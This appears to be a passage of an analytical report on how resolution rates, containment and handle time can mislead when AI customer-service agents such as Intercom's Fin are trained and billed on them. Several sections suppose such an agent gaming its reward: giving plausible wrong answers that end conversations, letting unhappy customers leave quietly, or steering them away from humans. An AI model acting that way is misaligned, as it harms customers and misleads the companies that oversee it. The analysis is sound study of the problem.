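| Apex 1.0 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% against 69.6% | 65% fewer |
| Apex 2.0 against Apex 1.0 | 8.6% more confirmed resolutions | 16.5% fewer |
| Apex for Procedures against Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% more confirmed resolutions | 37% fewer |

The 8.6% seems to be a relative increase. If customers had confirmed 250 resolutions per thousand conversations with Apex 1.0, they would confirm about 271 with Apex 2.0.

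Confirmed resolutions rose while hallucinations fell, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a model trained on resolutions learns to make up whatever ends the conversation. It is harder to tell how much the training contributed, because Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model and the product page doesn't explain how the company ran the comparison. The figures don't cover what customers did after the conversation, so retention could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

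The most important missing detail is the exact reward. Intercom has described its components in general terms but not how much each one counts. Outsiders can't tell whether the model gets as much reward for a well-judged handover as for an answer, how much it loses for a false promise, or whether a customer's return a week later counts at all. Intercom also declined to name the base model for Apex 1.0, telling VentureBeat only that it has hundreds of billions of parameters.

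The answer matters more because the same data is used to train later models. McCabe calls this a "flywheel": Intercom keeps training better models on its record of past conversations. According to an earlier notice from Fin, every resolved interaction would become a chance for the system to improve at finding answers. If some of the customers counted as resolved had actually given up, their conversations would become examples of success for the next model. The effects could also spread beyond Fin, since Intercom has opened the models to other companies that want to build their own agents (*Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*).

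### Copying what worked last time

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour without new training or a new version. After each conversation, the system saves a note of the problem, what the agent did and whether the case counted as a success. When a similar problem comes in, the system finds the closest notes and adds them to the model's instructions. The model tends to imitate these examples, so it becomes more likely to repeat actions that were counted as successes.

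A customer might accept the wrong explanation for a double charge and leave without replying. If the system marks that conversation as resolved, it will save the explanation in a note for use with the next customer who has a double charge. If that customer also leaves quietly, the system will record a second success. When the first customer returns on day nine, the system will correct its mistake only if it links the new conversation to the old note. An agent that can spend the company's money might also learn to give refunds too readily, because a refund tends to end a complaint.

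Early luck can matter a great deal when an agent learns from memory, because an agent that copies the first action that appears to work may never try a better one. Memory can also change an agent's behaviour within a day, before anyone has compared the old behaviour with the new. But memory is easier to repair than a trained model, because an engineer can find, read and delete the bad notes.

### Charging for each resolution

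Intercom charges its clients 99 cents for each conversation that Fin resolves. According to Stripe, which handles the billing, Intercom rejected the usual alternatives for two reasons. Software companies often charge for each employee who uses the product, but a client with 1,000 service staff might eventually need only 200, so Intercom's income would shrink as Fin improved. Charging for every conversation would have made clients pay even when Fin failed, and few of them trusted the technology at the time.

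The vendor justifies this price by distinguishing between resolving a customer's problem and deflecting the customer. Tabacof told The Experimentation Edge that a deflected customer may simply have been sent away without help, which is common with human staff too. Intercom therefore doesn't count a resolution if the customer leaves after negative feedback, or if the exchange never gets beyond a greeting. Tabacof thinks a higher resolution rate then benefits the customer who gets help, the client that saves staff time, and the vendor that collects the fee.

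This is persuasive as a comparison with paying for deflection. A fee for every conversation that never reached human staff would reward the vendor even when the customer had said the answer was useless. Under Intercom's price, the vendor has to do better than that, and it also takes on some of the risk. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution, the 99-cent price lost money at first and became profitable as Fin succeeded more often and cost less to run. The GTMnow Podcast (2026) mentions a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin misses its resolution targets.

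But Intercom can still earn the fee without solving the customer's problem, as the double charge shows. Under its billing terms, it charges for assumed resolutions as well as confirmed ones. It earns 99 cents if Fin refunds the £60 and the customer says thanks, and the same amount if Fin wrongly explains the charge away and the customer asks for nothing more. If the customer asks for a human, it earns nothing. The terms allow only one fee per conversation, so Intercom could earn a second if the customer starts a new conversation about the same problem.

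Since March 2026, Intercom has also charged 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a handover. For example, a shop could have Fin collect the details of every double charge and then pass them to its billing team. This removes the financial reason to avoid handovers that the client has planned for, but it doesn't help customers whose problems nobody anticipated.

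A small change in the resolution rate is worth real money to the vendor. At the 67% average resolution rate that VentureBeat reported in March, two million resolutions a week implies about three million conversations. Raising the rate by a tenth of a percentage point would add roughly 3,000 fees a week, or about $150,000 a year at the list price. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates".

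O'Reilly's reason was that Intercom can succeed only if its clients do. Clients can cancel, so a vendor that drove away their customers would eventually lose the clients too, which ought to restrain it. The strength of that restraint depends on what clients measure. It is weak if a client judges Fin by its resolution rate, because the client will then renew the contract on the basis of the same resolutions that Intercom bills for.

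### A reward that stops when the conversation ends

All four routes can favour an action because of how the conversation ended and ignore the action's effect on the customer. In a simple model of this problem, a conversation starts with the customer in some state *s*, which includes their problem, their history with the company and how close they are to leaving. The agent takes an action *a*, and the conversation receives a score *g*(*s*,*a*). The customer then moves to a new state *s*′, perhaps more trusting or closer to leaving for a competitor.

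If the score is in dollars, the long-run value of the action to the company is

$$Q(s,a) = g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where *P* is the probability of moving to each new state, *V* is the future profit from a customer in that state, and *γ*, slightly below 1, discounts that profit. Training on *g* alone drops everything after the plus sign.

Reinforcement learning can credit a question at the start of a conversation for a solution ten messages later. Training ignores what happens after the conversation because the designers chose to stop counting rewards when it ends.

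Suppose action A has the highest score. It also has the highest long-run value if, for every alternative B,

$$g(s,A) - g(s,B) \;\ge\; \gamma\big(E[V \mid s,B] - E[V \mid s,A]\big)$$

The terms on the right are the expected future profit after each action, so the extra score must be worth at least as much as any future profit that A gives up.

This condition often holds. Refunding a genuine double charge usually closes the case and keeps the customer, so A is the better choice on both counts. It also holds when the action can't affect future profit, as with a tourist who will never return or a customer who can't leave. It holds too when the score already includes an accurate forecast of future profit, though such a score is no longer a per-interaction metric.

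The condition fails in the following example. Action A closes 10 percentage points more conversations than action B, and each closed conversation saves the company $5. But A also raises churn by 3 points, and each point costs $3.33, the figure for the subscription customer with a $100 margin. Compared with B, A therefore saves $0.50 per conversation (10% of $5) but loses about $10 through churn (3 × $3.33), leaving the company about $9.50 worse off. An agent trained to maximise closed conversations will still choose A.

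A would be worth choosing only if it raised churn by less than 0.15 points. If the vendor charges 99 cents per resolution, it earns about 10 cents more per conversation from A, which the client pays on top of its loss.

How much this matters depends on how often an agent faces such a choice. If it comes up in one conversation in a hundred, the average loss is 9.5 cents per conversation. Suppose the same training also taught the agent to solve two more problems in every hundred conversations. At $5 each, those would bring in an average of 10 cents per conversation, slightly more than the loss, before counting any customers who stayed because their problem was solved. So a trained agent can do harm in some conversations and still be an improvement on average. Neither the formula nor Intercom's published figures show which effect is larger.

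Knox and van Oest's findings suggest that an agent should take more care over a customer's second complaint than the first. A company that wants this behaviour has to give the agent the customer's history and a reward that depends on that history.

### What changes when the worker is a model

Economists worked on a similar problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee who divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. In a simplified version, the employer pays a bonus *b* for each unit of effort *t*₁ on the measured task, and the employee chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

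$$b\,t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where *C* is the personal cost of the total effort. An hour on the unmeasured task costs the employee as much as an hour on the measured one and earns nothing, so any bonus at all will draw all the effort to the measured task. Without a bonus, an employee who doesn't mind a moderate amount of work has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom apply this to teachers, whose pupils might get better test scores and less encouragement to be curious if pay depended on the scores.

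The result is less stark if the two tasks help each other. Paying for resolutions gives engineers a reason to improve Fin's search of the help articles, and better search probably also reduces repeat contacts.

The model fits the vendor quite closely. Its engineers have limited time, so working on the resolution rate leaves them less time to find out whether customers came back. The vendor gets 99 cents for each extra resolution and no direct payment for a customer who stays with the client.

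Holmström and Milgrom's account fits the trained model less well. It applies in part, because the training update pushes towards what the grader rewards and gives no weight to anything else. In a particular conversation, the agent may also have to choose between closing the case and checking it again. But a language model doesn't give up free time to work harder, and it doesn't need extra pay for accepting an uncertain bonus, which is an important cost in their full model. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the language model knows about the reward or wants it.

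That difference makes some mistakes harder to undo. An employer who cancels a bad bonus can expect staff to stop chasing it, at least once the habit fades. A trained model keeps the behaviour after training ends, so the vendor has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version to remove it. The closest equivalent to a weaker bonus is to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. This preserves more of the model's earlier behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was good.

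Measurement, though, is much easier with a model. A call-centre manager can listen to only a few calls a week, which is one reason so much of the work went unmeasured. A vendor can have other models grade every answer for false promises or needless questions, as Intercom does for hallucinations, and add the results to the reward. But it can't yet grade whether a customer will renew in eleven months.

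## Closed conversations: silence, abandonment and access to a human

Many customers leave a conversation without saying whether the answer helped, so a vendor has to decide how to count them. If the vendor counts silence as success, an agent can raise its resolution rate by getting unhappy customers to leave without complaining. Containment has the same weakness, because it rises when a customer who wanted a human fails to reach one.

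### How vendors count silence

Intercom, which makes Fin, counts a conversation as an assumed resolution if the customer asks for nothing more within 24 hours of Fin's last answer (*Fin pricing*). SparrowDesk, another vendor, also waits 24 hours.

Intercom reverses some of its wrong guesses by removing the resolution and its fee when the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If the customer with the double charge replies to the old chat on day nine, the wrong explanation no longer counts as a success. The rules provide no such correction if the customer starts a new chat or phones the shop instead.

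A customer who leaves because they are frustrated with Fin's answer counts as an assumed resolution. Intercom acknowledges this and advises clients to set rules that make Fin hand over when it detects frustration. Intercom doesn't charge for those handovers. The definition for phone calls is looser still. Intercom counts an outcome when the caller asks a question, gets at least one answer and the call ends, which seems to include a caller who hangs up in frustration.

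Intercom's rule for abandoned conversations is sensible, but it can discourage clarifying questions. If Fin asks one and the customer never replies, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it. But if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer never replies, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution. Suppose one customer in five will leave after the next message whatever it contains. Those customers will count as resolved only if that message is a guess. An agent that can't tell a double charge from a temporary hold should ask, even though guessing would produce a higher resolution rate.

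Intercom also counts a resolution when a human employee steps in after Fin has answered, unless the customer had already asked for more help. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a client's post on Intercom's forum, describes the effect on a company that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums. When a machine broke down, visitors were often queuing, and Fin sometimes gave the venue's staff useless steps to try. If the company's staff cut in with the right answer, Intercom credited Fin with a resolution and charged for it. To avoid the charge, they would have had to wait for the venue's staff to work through the useless steps and then ask for a human.

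According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop clients from avoiding payment by interrupting correct answers. That's a real risk, but the rule also penalises clients for stepping in quickly to help a customer. In May 2025, an Intercom support engineer agreed in the same thread that stepping in should count as good judgement, and passed the complaint on. Intercom's current rules still count these conversations as resolved.

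On 12 March 2026, Intercom changed its billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes" and began charging for planned handovers, but the resolution rate does not include them. A shop that has Fin pass cases of double charging to its billing team therefore pays for each handover without improving its resolution rate.

Zendesk, a rival vendor, waits longer. Under rules that took effect on 18 May 2026, it waits until the customer has been quiet for 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". According to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the earlier rules, Zendesk by default checked conversations handled by its advanced agents for messaging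 two hours after the customer's first message.

The check should catch an agent that ignored the question or pointed the customer to an irrelevant article. It is much less likely to catch a plausible false statement, because the model evaluates only the text of the conversation. The wrong explanation of the double charge may look like a good answer because the evidence against it is in the payment records.

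| After the AI agent's last answer | Fin | Zendesk, since 18 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer says nothing | Assumed resolution after 24 hours; Intercom charges | Check after 72 hours; Zendesk charges only if the conversation passes |
| The customer returns to the same conversation the next day | Intercom cancels any resolution | The 72 quiet hours haven't passed, so no resolution yet |
| The customer asks for a human | No resolution, no charge | "Assisted escalation", no charge |

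Zendesk's billing became stricter than its reporting. Its headline "automated resolution rate" used to include only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says the rate now includes contained resolutions too, and warns clients that it may increase. A client with 600 verified and 100 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 60% to 70% with no change in the service. Contained resolutions include conversations that Zendesk's own model rated unsatisfactory.

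Less than a month earlier, Zendesk had criticised rivals for counting timed-out chats and generic replies as resolved. In one example, a customer reports a double charge, hears that the agent will look into it, and steps away until the chat times out. Zendesk doesn't bill for failures like that, and its dashboard shows the two kinds of resolution separately. But a manager who looks only at the headline rate could now mistake some of these failures for solved problems.

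### A thousand conversations

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300, the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Another 400 end in silence, and the remaining 300 go to human staff. With *C* confirmed conversations, *S* silent ones and *N* in total, the reported and true resolution rates are

$$\text{reported} = \frac{C+S}{N}, \qquad \text{true} = \frac{C+qS}{N}$$

where *q* is the share of silent customers whose problem the agent actually solved. The company reports 70%. If half the silent customers gave up, the true figure is 50%. If the company has no idea what *q* is, it knows only that the true figure is somewhere between 30% and 70%.

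Suppose the company then changes the agent, and 40 customers with unsolved problems leave quietly instead of asking for a human. Silent conversations rise to 440 and handovers fall to 260. The reported rate rises to 74%, but the agent still solves 500 problems, so the true rate stays at 50%.

The customers are worse off. If human staff solve every case that reaches them, the agent and the staff together solved 800 problems before the change and 760 after it. The share of customers whose problem was solved fell by four points, even though the reported rate rose by four. The company pays staff to handle 40 fewer cases, and a vendor charging 99 cents per resolution earns another $39.60.

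A company can estimate *q* by taking a random sample of, say, 200 silent conversations and checking the customers' accounts for a refund, a replacement or a later complaint through another channel. If half were solved, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points on *q* and under three points on the true resolution rate. This works well for problems that leave a record, such as a double charge, but less well for questions such as how to reset a router. The company could phone the customers who asked such questions, but those who gave up in annoyance may not answer.

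### Slower answers, more resolutions

Intercom accidentally found that making Fin wait before replying raised its resolution rate, even though its answers were no better. *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) describes the experiment, which Tabacof's team ran in late 2024 to learn how much speed mattered, because some language models give better answers but take longer. Comparing naturally fast and slow conversations wouldn't have settled the question, since Fin was slower at busy times, when different people were asking different questions.

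The team couldn't easily make Fin faster, so they randomly slowed some conversations. About 90% had no added delay, 4% had 5 seconds added, 3% had 10, 2% had 15 and 1% had 20. These proportions roughly matched the delays that already occurred, so neither the customers nor Intercom's clients would notice anything unusual. The team randomised each conversation separately, so a customer who had a slow conversation would probably get the normal speed next time.

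They expected more customers to give up, which would increase assumed resolutions. They also expected annoyance to reduce confirmed resolutions, positive feedback and satisfaction scores. Only the first prediction was right:

| Measure | Expected effect of delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overall resolution rate | No separate prediction | Up by as much as 2 percentage points |
| Assumed resolutions | Up | Up, accounting for most of the overall rise |
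| Confirmed resolutions | Down | Up about 0.4 points at the longer delays |
| Negative feedback | No separate prediction | No increase, and apparently a fall at longer delays |
| Satisfaction score | Down | No clear change, though more customers answered the survey |

For every 1,000 delayed conversations, Intercom would count up to 20 more as resolved. In perhaps four of those, the customer would say that the answer helped, and in the rest the customer would say nothing. Some of those silent customers may never have seen the answer. As Tabacof points out, Fin can deliver an answer without anyone reading it, so if a customer gets tired of waiting and closes the window, the conversation can still be counted as an assumed resolution.

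The result surprised the team enough that they ran two more tests. One added delays to Intercom's older Resolution Bot, which didn't use a language model and was much faster than Fin. The other used an unrelated change that sped Fin up by two seconds. The team added a third group that got the change plus a two-second delay to cancel the speedup. Both tests gave similar results, which makes a fluke or a data error much less likely.

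The rise in confirmed resolutions is harder to explain than the rise in assumed ones. If the delay had only driven customers away, fewer would have stayed to say that the answer helped. Tabacof thinks people took a slower reply as a sign of more effort or of a human behind it, and so valued the answer more. Consistent with this, some people complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast, and confirmed resolutions fell slightly when Fin showed customers in detail what it was doing while it "thought".

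Outside research supports this explanation. Felicia Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people a chatbot for everyday office tasks and varied how long it took to reply. According to NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, people who got answers after two seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than did people who waited nine or twenty seconds. The delay did not significantly change how people used the chatbot.

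Confirmed resolutions are therefore better evidence than silence, but they can also increase without better answers. Some customers may have benefited, since someone who trusts an answer may be more willing to follow its instructions and so fix the problem. But the same trust could lead someone to accept a wrong answer, and Intercom's metrics can't distinguish the two cases. They also don't show what happened to the extra silent customers, some of whom may have come back later or switched to another company.

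Intercom made Fin faster anyway. By 14 March 2025, the typical wait before an answer began to appear was seven seconds, 60% less than at its peak. Tabacof wrote that clients might be glad of a slightly higher resolution rate but would much prefer that their customers have the best possible experience. This is good evidence that a vendor can act against its main metric when it understands what is driving it. Two extra percentage points on the resolution rate would have been worth about $3 million a year in fees at Fin's March 2026 volume of roughly three million conversations a week.

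Before the experiment, the team had needed several attempts to make Fin's biggest speed improvement without lowering its scores, and had at first blamed the quality of the instructions. They later realised that the speed itself had caused part of the drop in scores. Intercom now accounts for speed in its A/B tests, for example by adding a third version that includes the change but takes as long as the original. A company that hadn't run the experiment could keep rejecting faster versions without knowing why they scored badly.

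The team also took ideas from the experiment for making Fin seem more human, such as replacing the word "thinking" with a typing indicator and removing unnecessary references to an "AI agent". Tabacof called the early results promising and said the team would stay within legal and moral limits. Even so, such changes may improve a score by changing what customers believe about the agent, without improving its answers.

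### Making a human hard to reach

An agent can raise containment by solving more problems. A company can also raise it by removing the button that leads to a human, having the agent repeatedly ask the customer to rephrase the question, or leaving the queue for human staff so long that people give up. Containment rises in every case because fewer conversations are handed over to a human. Obstructing customers is often easier than solving more of their problems, since hiding a button takes little time.

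The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned about this before most AI service agents existed. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), it predicted that companies would have strong financial incentives to move customers away from human support. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB warns about risks of chatbot use in consumer finance* (2023), the CFPB described "doom loops", in which a bot keeps repeating unhelpful jargon without offering a way to reach a person. Customers also complained of unreasonably long waits for human staff.

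The CFPB said that these experiences can reduce customers' trust in their bank, and warned that a bot may fail to recognise when a customer is exercising a legal right. A customer disputing a charge might get a link to a help page, give up and be counted as contained. Modern agents understand ordinary language far better than the scripted bots of 2023, so fewer people should get stuck by accident. But they could also be better at talking people out of asking for a human, if a company rewarded them for it. Complaints to a regulator can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

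Customers seem to dislike the arrangement even when the bot is honest about what it can do. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) begins with a survey of 400 people about a recent contact with a company. Almost four in five chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with about a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a human. But the bots solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while the humans solved 79% to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for bots and 3.1 for humans. People may misremember, and they probably took different problems to bots than to humans, but the trade-off between a shorter wait and a better chance of a solution is clear enough.

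A customer who only wants to save time can work out which to choose. With a human, the total time is the wait *w* plus the conversation *s*. With a bot that takes *b* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, it is

$$T_{\text{bot}} = b + (1-p)(w' + s)$$

where *w*′ is the wait for a human after the bot fails. Suppose the human queue takes 10 minutes, the human conversation 5 and the bot 3. Going straight to a human takes 15 minutes. A bot that solves just 38% of problems takes 12.3 minutes on average, so it's still the faster choice. If the company makes people wait 20 minutes after the bot fails, the average becomes 18.5 minutes and the customer should avoid the bot.

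Kagan and colleagues tested choices like this in online experiments. Participants chose repeatedly between a single stage with a guaranteed result and a quick first stage that might fail and send them to a queue. They then sat through three of their choices in real time, so careless answers could make them wait longer. In the main experiment, 597 people passed all the checks. Some versions labelled the channels as a human and a chatbot, and others gave no labels.

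People avoided the two-stage channel even when it was faster. In one version, the researchers removed the labels and the uncertainty, so participants knew exactly how long each channel would take. Someone minimising time would have picked the two-stage channel in 5.5 of every 11 choices on average. Participants picked it about 4.5 times when waits were short and 4.3 when they were long. They seemed to dislike the transfer itself. Uncertainty about whether the first stage would succeed put them off further. Kagan and colleagues call the combined reluctance "gatekeeper aversion".

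The word "chatbot" mattered less. When a bot and a human performed equally well and the process was the same, 49 of 100 people chose the human, which shows no overall preference. Labelling the first stage as a bot reduced its use only when the waits were longer. The waits in these experiments lasted seconds and nobody had a real problem, so the effect sizes may not carry over to an angry customer with £60 missing.

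The most useful finding for companies is that fewer people chose the bot when the wait for a human after a failure was longer. So blocking handovers can raise containment now but make customers less willing to try the bot next time. Containment won't reflect that reluctance if the company calculates it only from people who start with the bot. If everyone has to start there, customers can avoid the bot only by not dealing with the company at all.

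Kagan and colleagues also tried three remedies. Telling people the average total time for each channel made them more willing to use the bot, especially when waits were long. When waits were short, people were also more willing to use a bot that admitted it couldn't help than one that always suggested something. The researchers then estimated staffing costs using a model based on these choices. Giving people whose bot had failed a 10% shorter wait for a human cut the estimated costs by up to 14.7%, because more people tried the bot first. Combining all three remedies cut them by up to 19.7%.

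Those savings depend on the model's assumptions about queues and customers, but easier access to a human can reduce the number of human agents a company needs. A manager judged on containment might never try it, because the first visible effect could be more handovers.

### What customers think of bots

Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found more prejudice against bots than Kagan's team did in its experiments. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* reports their studies of real interactions in the laboratory and in the field. People rated identical service worse when a bot provided it, and they tended to believe that the company had automated to cut its own costs at their expense.

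The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research in settings that included coffee shops, hotel booking and phone service. In some cases the researchers told participants that a bot was human. Participants who thought they had dealt with a bot gave lower ratings, whether or not they had. They were also less willing to use the company again or recommend it. These are intentions rather than purchases, but they concern the customer's relationship with the company as well as the conversation.

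A difference between the experiments may explain their results. Participants in the waiting experiments had no company to be suspicious of and chose between two channels based only on how long each would take. Castelo's participants were judging a business, and could reasonably ask who benefited from its bot. If so, customers can find a bot acceptable to use and still think less of the company that made them use it.

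Castelo and colleagues found that the suspicion no longer affected ratings when the company shared its savings with customers through lower prices. People also rated the bot higher than the human when it was clearly better, as in one experiment where it answered every question much faster. A bot that keeps customers from reaching a human gives them evidence that their suspicion was right.

*Customers Are Ditching Companies* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more recent survey of 1,001 American adults, commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. More than half said they would give an automated system no more than three minutes before walking away, and more than half admitted to trying to get around one. About 30% did not trust AI at all to handle a complex request.

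The headline goes further than the survey, which asked people about their attitudes and what they would do but didn't track whether anyone left. Parloa also has an interest in the result, because companies worried about a bad bot are potential clients. Still, about 85% of respondents said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, which suggests that customers don't simply want humans.

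Many customers prefer a quick automated answer to a routine question. Someone who wants to know when a parcel will arrive gains little from waiting ten minutes to talk to a friendly person. For some purchases, customers may prefer a bot to a person. UX Psychology's *Do users prefer chatbots over humans* describes research by Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024), who found that people buying embarrassing products can respond better to a chatbot that is clearly a chatbot.

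There is also a good argument against treating every silent customer as a failure. A satisfied customer who has been told "your parcel will arrive on Thursday" normally doesn't reply, and asking them to confirm that the answer helped would waste their time. In the earlier example, a company that counted only confirmed resolutions would report a resolution rate of 30% when the true rate was 50%. It might then replace a useful AI agent with a slower human service that customers like less.

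But the argument works only for questions where the customer can recognise a good answer. A customer asking about a parcel will know by Thursday evening whether the agent was right, while one asking about a double charge may not discover for more than a week that the agent was wrong. If a company reports one resolution rate for both kinds of question, and most of its questions are about parcels, the failures on double charges will barely affect that rate.

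### The right to ask for a human

Some companies, including the payments firm Klarna, have promised customers access to a human, and governments have begun to require it. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 28 September 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a customer asks for a human, a covered company must try to connect them within 15 minutes or else schedule a callback within one business day, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

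*California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the California law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a service chatbot to customers in the state. The law applies to phone and digital channels and bars companies from presenting a chatbot as a human. That would limit how human a vendor could make its agent seem to improve its scores.

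There is no equivalent federal law, though other states are passing their own, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026). *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported in July that new EU rules would let shoppers ask for a human instead of a chatbot.

Spain's rules are much more detailed. Its customer service law took effect on 28 December 2025, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply. It covers large companies and basic services such as energy, water and transport. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own sectors first. The text in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), bars companies from offering only automated service. A bot must let the customer ask for a human at any point, and companies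 must answer 95% of those requests, on average, in under three minutes. They also can't cut a customer off because the wait is too long.

Spain also limits what a company can infer from silence. If a complaint is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to supply what's missing before it can treat the case as resolved. If it then blames the customer for the delay, it must prove that it warned the customer what would happen. This is a much higher standard than closing a chat after 24 hours without a reply. The law's requirements are less clear when the customer gets a complete but wrong answer and doesn't reply.

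The law also requires most of the companies it covers to have an outside audit of their service measurements, usually every year. The auditor has to check that each quality standard is measured to within 5% of its true value. These standards include waiting times and deadlines, so a company couldn't satisfy the audit with a resolution rate alone.

A right to speak to a human helps only customers who know they need one. Someone who believes the second £60 charge will disappear by itself has no reason to ask for one. For that customer, two other Spanish rules may matter more. A company must respond to complaints about wrongful charges within five days, and if it rejects a complaint, it must give precise and complete reasons. An agent that had to explain why this charge was a temporary hold would first have to look at the payment.

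## Handle time: when faster service creates more work or loses customers

Human call centres save on wages by keeping calls short, but tasks such as looking up a payment take time. Ending a call early saves little if the customer has to ring again the next day, and it can cost far more than it saves if the customer gives up and switches to a competitor.

### What replaces handle time for an AI agent

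An AI service agent earns no wages and can hold thousands of conversations at once, so the length of each one matters less to the company. Speed is still good publicity. Klarna, for example, announced how much faster its agent resolved cases.

The company also pays for computing. That cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes, so it grows with the number of turns, or exchanges between customer and agent. It can grow faster than the number of turns because the model works from the whole conversation so far each time it replies. On the phone, the company may also pay by the minute for the line and the speech software. If the agent hands the case to a human, the company pays for that person's time as well.

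Reducing one of these costs can increase the other. Suppose a clarifying question adds 2 cents of computing and a handover takes $5 of staff time. The question covers its cost if it prevents one handover in 250 conversations, but an agent trained to keep conversations short might never ask it. Intercom's training reward for Fin included a score for length.

### The callback model

Suppose each contact takes *s* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*, and every customer whose problem isn't solved comes back. The total time per problem is

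$$T = s + (1-p)s + (1-p)^2s + \cdots = \frac{s}{p}$$

Ten-minute contacts that solve 80% of problems take 12.5 minutes per problem solved. If the company cuts contacts to seven minutes and they solve only 50%, each solved problem takes 14 minutes. Handle time falls by 30%, but total work grows by 12%. The centre also gets 60% more calls because more customers have to call back, and a manager might easily mistake this for rising demand.

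The result can reverse if some customers give up, either by switching to a competitor or by living with the problem. If a share *c* of unsolved customers return after each failed contact, the total time and the share who eventually give up are

$$T = \frac{s}{1-c(1-p)}, \qquad G = \frac{(1-c)(1-p)}{1-c(1-p)}$$

| | Ten minutes, 80% solved | Seven minutes, 50% solved |
|---|---|---|
| Total time per problem if every unsolved customer returns | 12.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
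| Total time per problem if half return and half give up | 11.1 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Customers who leave unsolved if half give up each time | 11% | 33% |

The faster policy now looks 16% cheaper, because customers who have given up take no more staff time. In this example, it looks cheaper whenever fewer than 83% of customers with unsolved problems come back.

At $30 an hour for staff, the faster policy saves about $890 per thousand problems, but 222 more customers give up. If three of them stop being customers, and each was worth $333, as in the earlier subscription example, the company loses more than it saved.

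In the model, every attempt has the same chance of success. But customers who call back probably have harder problems than those who don't, so callbacks are likely to take more time than the formula predicts.

A company that uses an AI agent also has less financial reason to prevent callbacks. It pays only for some computing instead of another seven minutes of wages, but the callback still takes seven minutes of the customer's time.

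### Problems solved per hour

If every customer whose problem isn't solved returns, the number of problems an employee solves per hour is a better measure than handle time. An employee who takes ten minutes per call and solves 80% of problems solves 4.8 an hour. One who takes seven minutes and solves 50% solves only 4.3, despite answering more calls.

De Véricourt and Zhou (2005), in *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure*, used this measure to work out who should take each call to minimise the total time a customer spends getting a problem solved, including waiting and callbacks. They proved that a call should go to one of the employees who solve the most problems per hour whenever one is free. If they are all busy, it can be better to keep the caller waiting than to use someone who solves fewer. In simulations, choosing the best employee available usually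 worked almost as well as the ideal policy. The results barely changed when customers waited several hours before calling back.

The work grew out of a problem at a large European telecoms company, where customers had to talk to more than three employees on average to get one issue resolved. In the callback model, that means fewer than a third of contacts succeeded.

De Véricourt and Zhou assume that dissatisfied customers call back instead of leaving. If half of them give up, a centre that counts a problem as solved when the customer doesn't call back will credit the faster employee with 6.4 solved problems an hour and the slower one with 5.4, and will wrongly send calls to the faster one.

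### What a contract pays for

A company that outsources its calls also has to decide what to pay for. In *Service Outsourcing*, Zhou and Ren (2010) review research on outsourcing contracts, including their own model from *Call Center Outsourcing*. In that model, a vendor decides how many people to employ and how much effort to put into quality, for example through training or technical support. More effort solves more problems, but with diminishing returns.

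If the company pays for each call, the vendor makes no effort on quality, because it bears the cost and gets nothing in return. Paying for each solved problem produces some effort, but still too little. With λ customers and a fee *b* per solved problem, the vendor stops increasing its effort *e* at the first condition below, whereas the best level for the vendor and company together satisfies the second:

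$$b\lambda p'(e) = c_e, \qquad (r+c_g)\lambda p'(e) = c_e$$

Here *p*′(*e*) is how much the share of problems solved rises with a little more effort, *c*ₑ is the cost of that effort, *r* is what a solved problem earns the company, and *c*<sub>g</sub> is the goodwill the company loses when a problem goes unsolved. The fee is normally lower than *r* + *c*<sub>g</sub>, so the vendor stops adding effort too soon.

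The same reasoning applies to an AI vendor that charges 99 cents per resolution. Suppose a solved problem is worth $5 to the client, and an improvement would solve one more problem in every hundred conversations. The improvement is worth 5 cents per conversation to the client but earns the vendor only about 1 cent. If it costs the vendor 3 cents per conversation, the vendor has no direct reason to make it, even though the two companies together would gain. The model also assumes that the vendor is paid only for problems it solved, so it omits the incentive to bill the client for customers who gave up.

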